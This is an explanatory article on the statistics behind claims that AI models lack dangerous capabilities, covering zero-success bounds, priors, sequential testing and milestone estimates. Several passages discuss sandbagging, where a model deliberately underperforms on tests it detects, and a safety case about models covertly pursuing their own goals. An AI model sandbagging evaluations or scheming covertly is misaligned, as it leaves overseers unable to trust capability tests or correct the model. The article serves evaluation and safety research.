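# Prediction intervals and safety margins for claims that an AI model will still fail

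## What an inability claim says, and for how long it must hold

An inability argument is an argument that an AI model is acceptably safe because it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, test new models for dangerous skills such as breaking into computer networks or helping an amateur make a biological weapon. If a model does badly enough on the tests, the developer can release it without the heavier safeguards that a more capable model would need. The developer treats the model's repeated failures, sometimes all scores of zero, as evidence of what it cannot do now and will still be unable to do for some time after its release.

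Inability is one basis for a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments open to an AI developer into four kinds: the model is unable to do the harm (inability), safeguards stop it (control), it could do the harm but reliably does not (trustworthiness), or, for systems too complex for people to judge, a credible AI adviser vouches for it (deference). The paper compares the model to a robber who might steal a diamond. In the inability case the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet, so the diamond is safe whether or not it is locked up.

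According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers arguably already make inability arguments in system cards, the reports they publish with new models, but these arguments no longer hold once models cross dangerous capability thresholds. A developer who then relies on safeguards must still show that neither users nor the model can get round them, which is another claim about something a model cannot do.

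### The argument as a set of premises

In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute) and the Centre for the Governance of AI published a template for such arguments. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses computer attacks as its example. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks that claim down into statements that a test can check.

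The first step is a risk model, which consists of a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. In the example from Goemans and colleagues, the AI model lifts a technical novice to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Developers can concentrate on the easiest scenarios, since a model too weak for these is probably too weak for harder ones. They can't test a model by having it attack a real power grid, so they then pick proxy tasks, which stand in for the dangerous task. Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a string of text hidden in a practice system. Finally, the developer runs the model on these tasks and compares the result with what an apprentice would score.

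Without the cyber detail, the argument has this form:

1. Anyone or anything able to do the dangerous task could also do the proxy tasks.
2. The testers brought out the model's best performance on the proxy tasks.
3. The model failed the proxy tasks.
4. Therefore the model cannot do the dangerous task.

Premise 2 concerns elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance. For the most serious threats, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep revising all of these until returns diminish. "Failed" in premise 3 means scoring below a threshold, which need not be zero.

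Clymer and colleagues give much the same list but add the premise that the model must remain unable to do the proxy tasks throughout the deployment window, even as it learns or people modify it. The deployment window is the period for which the developer proposes to run the model.

The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a short summary for general readers, describes this as the implicit argument behind any use of capability tests to show that a system is safe. The conclusion follows if every premise is true. Developers will have some doubt about each premise, but Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats a claim as certain once it has been substantiated. They leave adding probabilities to future work. If five premises are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 77%. If any of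 them is false, the conclusion might still be true, but the argument would no longer support it.

### The tested model, the improved model and the successor

A test record describes one model on particular days, with particular prompts and tools, but a release decision also covers later dates and other prompts and tools. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which the company replaced in February 2026, set three separate requirements for an inability claim. The first was strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the relevant skills. The second was a demonstration that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful results from the model. The third was a forecast of how much test results would improve before the next full round of testing.

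For the model as tested, the uncertainty is ordinary sampling error. Under fixed conditions, the model has some success rate per attempt, p, which testers can estimate more precisely by running more attempts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that such a rate is a joint property of the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how the testers sample trials. A different elicitation procedure can therefore change the rate even if the model is unchanged.

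After release, a model's original weights (the numbers that training produced) stay fixed, but users find better prompts, fine-tune the model, or write better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Nobody has yet measured how much these changes will improve the model, and running the old prompts another thousand times does not reduce that uncertainty. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that a team of testers can plausibly outperform a lone terrorist but cannot represent a whole research community whose methods keep improving. It suggests forecasting the improvement or repeating the tests as methods advance, though repeating them helps only while the developer still controls the weights. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a safety margin for models that outsiders might modify or steal in the months after testing,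 and acknowledged that the effect was very difficult to estimate.

The successor does not exist when the tests take place. Under the same policy, a new model needed a full assessment only if it had at least four times the "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency) of the last one assessed, or if six months of improvements in elicitation had built up. The developer could therefore release a model with three times the effective compute three months later based on its predecessor's results, unless the responsible officer decided otherwise. The uncertainty about such a model is forecast uncertainty, because someone has to estimate how capability has been growing, extend the trend, and allow for the chance that the next model does not follow it.

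An inability claim has to hold for the whole assessment interval, which is the time, or the amount of development, between one full assessment and the next. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules a risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis when the company publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should trip when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next assessment. Google calls the slack in this arrangement a safety buffer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked Google down for not describing what the buffer is or what determines how often the tests run.

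The forward-looking part of the claim has drawn some of the sharpest criticism. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines a published argument that Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the critical level. But DeepMind is working to build many of the abilities that the safety case relies on models lacking, because they make better products. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

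*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions separately for existing and future models. One assumption about future models is that warning signs appear well before the dangerous capability, with a gap in training compute wide enough for testers to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can robustly justify this assumption, since the warning signs and the capability might appear together.

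### The floor, and why the number of attempts matters

Suppose two models each attempt the same proxy task 20 times. One succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, the other once in 50,000. The first is fifty times as likely to succeed on any given attempt, but there is a 98% chance that both score 0 out of 20. Both models are on the floor, the region where measured success is zero or no better than chance and real differences between models do not show in the score.

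More attempts bring the difference into view, at a price. With independent attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success is:

| Attempts | Model succeeding 1 time in 1,000 | Model succeeding 1 time in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2% |
| 50,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

The same arithmetic affects any forecast of when failure will end. The first nonzero success is the first model, date or scale at which a task is solved at least once in a stated number of attempts. Suppose the success rate on a task rises tenfold each year across a line of models. A tester who gives each model 1,000 attempts has an even chance of seeing a success once the rate reaches about 1 in 1,400. A tester who gives each model 20 attempts doesn't have an even chance until the rate reaches about 1 in 29, some 20 months later. A predicted date for the first success therefore means little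 unless the forecaster states the number of attempts.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero or near-zero results published by several developers, which measured different things. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's was a count of tasks, each attempted 30 times. Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts per challenge, depending on complexity, and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. A 0% reported without a denominator may be a small success rate rounded down.

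### Intervals, tolerance and margin

If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 attempts at an easier task, a 95% confidence interval for its success probability p runs from about 30% to 50%. A confidence interval is a range, computed from data, for a fixed unknown quantity. A 95% prediction interval for the number of successes in the next 10 attempts runs from 1 to 7. A prediction interval is a range for an observation not yet made, so it has to account for the randomness in that observation as well as the uncertainty about p.

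Extra data narrows the confidence interval much more than the prediction interval. If the model had succeeded in 4,000 of 10,000 attempts, the confidence interval would shrink to between 39% and 41%, but the prediction interval for the next 10 attempts would still run from 1 to 7 successes. The same distinction applies to trends. Penn State's *Lesson 8*, a course text on regression, distinguishes the mean response at a given point on a fitted line from the value of a new observation there. A successor model is a new observation, so using a confidence interval for the trend instead of a prediction interval makes the forecast look more certain than it is. The test of either kind of interval is its coverage, the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the stated range.

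A decision-maker's tolerance is the highest probability of a wrong inability claim that they accept for a stated period. The period must be stated because a 1% chance of error in every six months comes to about 2% a year. Clymer and colleagues use a related threshold, an upper limit on the probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe during the deployment window, and give 0.1% as an example. That limit is not a tolerance as defined here, because a model may have a dangerous capability and never cause a catastrophe. Goemans and colleagues preferred a qualitative threshold, arguing that nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably.

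The safety margin is the distance, on a stated scale, between the model's assessed capability and the level at which the inability claim would fail. Clymer and colleagues propose measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can do nothing harder than the second task in a series of increasing difficulty, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that task and the dangerous one. This method requires tasks that the model can sometimes do. The margin can't be determined from a score of 0 out of 20 on the hardest task alone, and two models with that score could have very different margins. The AI Security Institute adds that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because doubts about the proxies and the threshold itself matter more there.

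### Premises that statistics cannot supply

Even a perfect estimate of p on a proxy task doesn't show that the proxy is necessary for the harm. If there is another way to do the dangerous task, failure at the proxy is little evidence that a model can't do it. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers with enough expertise might be able to justify the claim that a proxy is necessary for human misuse, because they can hope to understand the attackers' options. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might use methods that no person would.

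The problem is clearest in indirect inability arguments, where the developer shows only that the model lacks some supposed prerequisite. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) sketches one in which a model cannot manipulate people because it lacks situational awareness, strategic planning or an understanding of other minds. DeepMind's case had a similar premise, that severe harm requires stealth at the level of the most skilled humans. Barrett and colleagues found counterexamples outside AI that involved no stealth. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in July 2024, and a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 led to losses of more than $460 million. The reviewers concluded that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the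 claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the DeepMind case, still lists non-human strategies as an open objection to its inability branch. According to the paper, many of the objections would defeat an inability argument alone, but the reworked case survives them because it relies mainly on control.

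An inability claim also assumes that the model is not holding back, and statistics cannot establish this premise either. Goemans and colleagues distinguish prosaic under-elicitation, where the testers do not try hard enough, from sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. In 2024 they thought frontier models were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Kaur, writing in July 2026, assumes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, and explains why repeating the tests is a poor defence. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, all its failures result from that policy. A thousand failures may then carry little more information than a few, and a bound on p that treats them as independent will be too tight.

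Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions is the usual check for underperformance. Clymer and colleagues called supervised fine-tuning the gold standard for inability arguments, but noted that it can miss a capability when the model's best strategy differs from the human demonstrations. Redwood Research lists more ordinary reasons for a model to underperform, such as an aversion to harmful tasks that emerges even in a model trained only to be helpful, or a habit of imitating what a human would write. Researchers still disagree about whether elicitation can ever establish a true upper bound on capability.

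## What a record of zeros shows about the model that was tested

We assume for now that the proxy task is a good one and that the model is not holding back. If the model fails all n attempts under fixed conditions, its success rate p could still be above zero, and n determines how high p could plausibly be.

### The highest success rate that the failures leave open

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. Ten failures in a row would occur in only about one test in a thousand if the model succeeded half the time, but in 35% of tests if it succeeded 10% of the time. Ten failures therefore practically rule out a 50% success rate but are weak evidence against a 10% rate.

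The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record of all failures has a probability of exactly 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound for zero successes. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the equation reduces to np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. The bound is then about 3/n, an approximation called the "rule of three".

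| Failures, no successes | Exact 95% bound on p | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |

Halving the bound takes about twice as many attempts. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the formula to false alarms from a detector of AI-written text and reports that a bound below 0.1% needs 2,995 trials with no false alarms. Two-sided intervals give a slightly higher bound, 0.71% after 520 failures, because they leave only 2.5% in the upper tail.

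Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal warning that zero events do not mean zero risk. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated the warning to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use 3/n for a side effect that never appeared in trials, even though this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

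Tests of AI models on long tasks often include very few attempts. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", a network with operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

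If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts, as it did on the other network, its failures were compatible with a success rate as high as 26%. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, all three successes would still come from the newer one about 10% of the time. The Cooling Tower results alone therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better, though it probably was, since it also completed the other network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3.

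### From a bound on the rate to a forecast of further attempts

After release, people will make many more attempts, and the developer needs to know how likely one of them is to succeed. The upper bound doesn't answer this. *Two Conformal Constructions* states that the bound is neither a probability distribution for the rate nor a prediction that the zeros will continue. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that the units can also differ, because a clean record can consist of single attempts from prepared starting points, while the risk in deployment comes from whole campaigns.

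Suppose a model has failed 100 times and will make 100 more attempts. The value of p that best fits the data is zero, which implies no chance of a success. The upper bound of 3% implies a 95% chance of at least one. Neither is a sensible forecast, because each treats a single value of p as the truth. A forecaster has to average over the possible values of p, weighted by their plausibility. This requires a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each value was before the test.

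The simplest choice is a uniform prior, under which every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start. After n failures, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Averaging (1 − p)^m over this density gives the chance that the next m attempts all fail, which is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m / (n + m + 1)

With n and m both 100, that is 100/201, or about 50%.

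Another standard choice is the Jeffreys prior, which is also supposed to represent near-ignorance but puts more weight on values near 0 and 1. The chance of at least one success is then close to 1 − √(n/(n + m)), or about 29% in this example.

Neither prior gives any weight to p being exactly zero. Suppose instead that a forecaster starts out 50% sure that the model cannot do the task and spreads the other 50% uniformly over values of p between 0 and 1. After 100 failures, the forecaster should be 99% sure that the model can't do it, and the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 0.5%.

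| Further attempts after 100 failures | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | 50% on p = 0, rest uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9% | 5% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 50% | 29% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 70% | 0.9% |

Every column uses the same 100 failures. The low numbers on the right come largely from a prior belief that the model might be entirely incapable, which is what the test was supposed to establish. A developer who reports such a forecast should therefore publish the prior with it.

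Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that forecasters should put real knowledge into the prior, because supposedly neutral priors give such different results when no events have been observed. In their example from radiology, an old contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% bound falls to 0.11%, and the chance that the next patient reacts is 0.022%.

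AI testers have similar knowledge, such as results for earlier models or for easier versions of the same task. But it is less reliable than the radiologists' knowledge because models improve quickly, so a prior centred on the success rate of last year's model could be far too low.

Winkler and colleagues also warn against using the upper bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations. One of them had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate made the danger look smaller: it gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of that rate, based on a prior informed by medical experts, gave 5.3%. The same thing can happen when a developer compares two models. If the old model scored 0 out of 100 and the developer records its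 success rate as 3%, a new model that scores 3 out of 100 will appear no better.

### How far a clean record should move belief

Kaur approaches the problem by comparing two specific hypotheses. Under one, the model's rate has an unacceptable value, p_u; under the other, it has a lower, acceptable value, p_s. The paper concerns harmful outputs from prompts, but the mathematics is the same for successes at a dangerous task. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is its probability under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

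Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after the test, so a ratio near 1 means the test barely changes the odds. Failures are informative only when an unacceptable model would probably have succeeded at least once. If a model fails all 520 attempts, and the unacceptable success rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, the ratio is 0.77, and a 50% prior probability that the model is unacceptable falls to about 44%. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls to about 7%.

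If a decision-maker wants the ratio to be no higher than some threshold τ, rearranging the formula gives the sample size:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)] ≈ −ln τ / (p_u − p_s)

When p_s is half of p_u, shifting the odds tenfold takes 458 attempts without a success if p_u is 1%, and 4,602 if it is 0.1%. Kaur uses this 50% gap because safety reports commonly claim reductions of that size. An inability argument usually makes the stronger claim that the model practically never succeeds. Setting p_s to zero to represent that claim halves the required number of attempts.

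Kaur also tabulates what the paper calls the false-certification probability, the chance that a model with a given true rate produces no successes at all:

| True success rate | 250 attempts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
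| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a model with a success rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually score zero on any of them. The table does not give the probability that a model with a score of zero is dangerous, because that also depends on how likely it was before the test that the model was dangerous.

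The threshold τ can come from the costs of the two possible errors. Let L be the cost of deploying an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Deploying has the lower expected cost when the odds after the test are at most 1/L. Since those odds are O × Λ, the clean record has to achieve

Λ ≤ τ = 1 / (L × O)

If an unsafe deployment is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01. Kaur calculates that this takes 915 clean attempts when p_u is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

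The required number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of L. If the mistake is 10,000 times as bad as a delay, instead of 100 times, the number only doubles, from 915 to 1,829. Lowering the unacceptable success rate by a factor of 100 multiplies the number by about 100. The size of the test therefore depends much less on how bad the disaster would be than on what success rate would be dangerous. That rate depends on how many people can use the model and how often, because a rate of 1 in 10,000 is negligible if a few people will try it a few times but serious if thousands can use it repeatedly.

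With a budget of 100,000 attempts, a clean record cannot halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. For categories in that range, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

### Testing the test

A model may score zero because the test is broken. A missing tool, a badly worded instruction or too short a time limit will make a capable model fail as well as an incapable one. Testers can check for this by giving the same test, under the same conditions, to a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. If the control also fails, the zeros are little evidence that the new model lacks the capability.

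The control also provides an estimate of one rate in the calculation, the chance q1 that the test procedure produces a success from a model that has the capability. Kaur uses q1 and q0, the chance of a success from a model that lacks the capability, in place of the two assumed rates. The likelihood ratio of n failures is then [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n. Suppose an incapable model never passes, so q0 is zero. If the control succeeds in 90% of attempts, one failure by the new model divides the odds that it is capable by ten. If the control succeeds in only 10%, it takes ten failures to reduce those odds to about a third of their starting value.

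A failure is weak evidence that a model is harmless if harmless models trigger the test almost as often as capable ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a capable model triggers the test with probability q1 = 0.9 and a harmless model with probability q0 = 0.85. Five failures then provide slightly less evidence than one failure would if q0 were 0.1. In capability testing, q0 can be above zero if a model can guess the answer or exploit a bug in the scoring.

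By this reasoning, a few attempts with a sensitive test can provide as much evidence as thousands with an insensitive one. But this conclusion depends on the control, whose success rate testers must also estimate. If the control succeeds in all ten of its attempts, the 95% lower bound on its rate is only 74%, by the same formula with successes and failures exchanged. A control that does the task easily is also a poor substitute for a model that can barely do it. q1 also doesn't account for a model that recognises the test and underperforms on purpose when the control did not. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often those models succeed.

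### Attempts that are not independent

In all these formulas, the number of trials is the number of independent attempts. When a skilled tester makes a hundred attempts and adjusts each one based on the last, Kaur counts the whole series as a single trial. A second trial would need a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

A milder problem arises when attempts fall into groups, such as repeated runs of one task or rewordings of one prompt. Attempts in the same group tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction is the design effect:

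design effect = 1 + (k − 1)ρ

Here k is the number of attempts in each group, and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same group, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical results). The effective sample size is the total number of attempts divided by the design effect.

Suppose 520 attempts consist of 52 tasks with ten runs each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample is about 274. The bound on the success rate rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is about 95 and the bound is about 3%. Kaur treats this calculation as a rough guide and recommends publishing the ordinary bound alongside one from a statistical model that lets the success rate vary between groups.

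Testers normally estimate ρ by checking whether successes cluster in certain groups, which they can't do when the record contains no successes. Instead, they have to borrow a value from easier tasks or stronger models and hope that it applies.

Extra runs of the same tasks also do nothing to show how the model would do on different ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is

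(variance between tasks)/M + (average variance within a task)/(M × N)

Raising N shrinks only the second term. Suppose a model fails each of ten tasks 1,000 times. The testers can be fairly sure that it can't do those ten. But if it could do one in five tasks of that type, there would still be an 11% chance that a random set of ten included none it could do. The 10,000 failures therefore provide little more evidence than one failure per task would that the model would also fail an eleventh task. Milletarì and Kundu assume that the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, which may not hold when testers pick tasks by hand.

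Published reports rarely contain the information needed for such corrections. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur points out that the company had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers could therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, although users encounter individual responses. In nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no measure of harm, and none that reported the dependence between attempts.

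### Planning the test and deciding when to stop

In most research, a study that is too small finds no significant effect. When the study tests for a dangerous capability, that result is reassuring, so the developer has an incentive to run a weak test. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reverses the burden of proof. Its test assumes that the model's success rate is at least some threshold p0, and concludes that the rate is lower only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption. With a threshold of 1% and a 5% chance of error, this takes at least 299 attempts, even if the model fails every one, so a test with 20 attempts can't pass any model at that threshold, however incapable.

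They also derive a sequential version, in which the tester checks the evidence after every attempt and stops once it is strong enough. They find that this version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. The method, called the sequential probability ratio test, dates from the 1940s. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) describes a form in which the tester compares p0 with a lower rate p1 and keeps a running score. Each failure adds ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)] and each success adds ln(p1/p0), which is negative. The tester declares the rate low if the score reaches an upper boundary and high if it falls to a lower one.

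With p0 at 1%, p1 at 0.1%, and a 5% limit on each kind of error, a test of fixed size needs 628 attempts and allows up to two successes. The sequential test ends after 326 attempts if all of them fail, and each success cancels the evidence from 254 failures. For a model whose true rate is 0.1%, it takes a little over 400 attempts on average, about a third fewer than the fixed test. It still needs at least the minimum of 299 failures, so it saves no attempts compared with a test that accepts only a clean record of that length, but it offers a principled way to continue after a success.

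Without such a rule, testers may be tempted to explain a success away and start counting again. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 5% chance of producing no successes in 299 attempts. If the testers allow themselves ten fresh starts, the chance that at least one run has no successes rises to about 40%. "Anytime-valid" methods keep their guarantee whenever testing stops, as long as the tester keeps the whole record. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one to bound the combined probability of all kinds of failure that have not yet appeared, which is a broader question than whether a model will succeed at one known task.

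Developers usually make several inability claims at once, and each additional claim raises the chance that at least one is wrong. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore include corrections for testing many capabilities. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With ten claims and a total permitted error of 5%, each claim is allowed 0.5%, and a 1% threshold then requires at least 528 straight failures instead of 299.

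In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) warn that strict corrections of this kind can hide real risks in experiments that measure how much a model helps people do harm. Those experiments start by assuming that the model doesn't help. The advice seems opposite because a stricter standard makes danger harder to detect in those experiments but makes safety harder to declare in Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety, and they judge that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have inadequate samples.

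Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reach a similar conclusion about capability tests. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that reported a model lacked a capability were too small to support the thresholds implied by the evaluations' own policy claims.

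## Estimating success rates too small to observe directly

Measuring a very low success rate directly takes thousands or millions of attempts, and a single attempt at a long task can be expensive. Researchers have looked for related quantities that are easier to measure: progress through parts of the task, how much help the model needs, its success on similar tasks, and the small probability it assigns to a dangerous answer. Each can support a far lower estimate than the direct bound of about 3/n from n failed attempts, but only with an extra assumption.

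### Splitting the task into milestones

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They designed it for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Testers divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. They start the agent several times from a prepared state at the beginning of each milestone, as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and record how often it gets to the next. The estimate for the whole task is the product:

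P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(last milestone, given all the others)

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each with probability 1 in 20, so it completes the task 1 time in 400. In 100 complete runs, there is a 78% chance of seeing no success, and about 95 of the runs end at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. With 100 separate attempts at each milestone, the chance of seeing no success at one or both is only about 1%. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) shows that splitting a task into milestones reduces the variance of the estimate if the method's assumptions hold. In this example, the variance falls to about a tenth of what it is with complete runs.

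Phuong and colleagues also used the method when the agent passed no milestones. On "Implement paper", a task with four milestones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. With a uniform prior for each milestone, each model's forty failures gave a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one trial. If a model had failed forty complete runs, the 97.5% upper bound calculated directly from those runs would have been 8.8%.

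### What a failed attempt erases

A bound on one trial doesn't determine the risk over a long series of attempts. In October 2026, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalysed the "Implement paper" record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, counting each try at a single milestone as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, it supports only 10.

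In the first case, the agent needs four successes in a row. If its success rate at each milestone is p, a given run of four attempts succeeds with probability p⁴. Such a run can start at B − 3 places in a series of B attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p⁴. In the second case, the agent needs only four successes, with any number of failures in between. While B × p is small, the chance is about (Bp)⁴/24. Doubling the number of attempts therefore roughly doubles the risk in the first case but multiplies it by about 16 in the second.

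The forty failures are compatible, at the 97.5% level, with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, the chance of completing the task is:

| Attempts | Every failure erases all progress | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 65% |
| 169 | 0.9% | over 99.9% |

An agent that fails a step in a real task may keep all, some or none of its progress. An agent that saves its code to disk keeps much of its work, whereas an intruder who sets off an alarm may have to start over. This difference also determines how much testing a claim needs. In Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' analysis, showing that an agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-milestone task in a million attempts takes about 1,200 failures if progress is lost and about 16 million if it is kept. The reanalysis does not contradict Phuong and colleagues'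 bound, because they made no claim about repeated attempts. But it shows that a developer can't apply the bound to deployment without knowing how much progress an agent keeps after a failure.

### When the product is too low

Multiplying the success rates is valid only if the agent cannot succeed without reaching every milestone, and if it succeeds from the prepared states at least as often as it would after reaching the same points by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the second condition the transport assumption and note that the milestone tests do not check it.

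Multiplying the success rates for separate milestones can underestimate the overall rate when success at each milestone has a common cause. For example, in 1% of campaigns on a two-milestone task, an agent might happen to choose an approach that makes every step succeed, while in the other 99% every step fails. Tests that start afresh at each milestone would measure a 1% success rate at both, and the product would be 1 in 10,000. But an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true rate is 1 in 100.

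The result depends more on this assumption as the number of milestones grows. With a rate of 8.8% at each of four milestones, the product is about 1 in 16,600. If the testers had divided the same forty runs among eight milestones and the agent had still failed every one, the same calculation would give about 1 in 275 million. Some of that drop would be justified, because shorter steps should be easier and failing all of them would be stronger evidence of low ability. But nearly all of it comes from multiplying eight numbers instead of four, and a single cause that affected several steps could make the estimate wrong by orders of magnitude.

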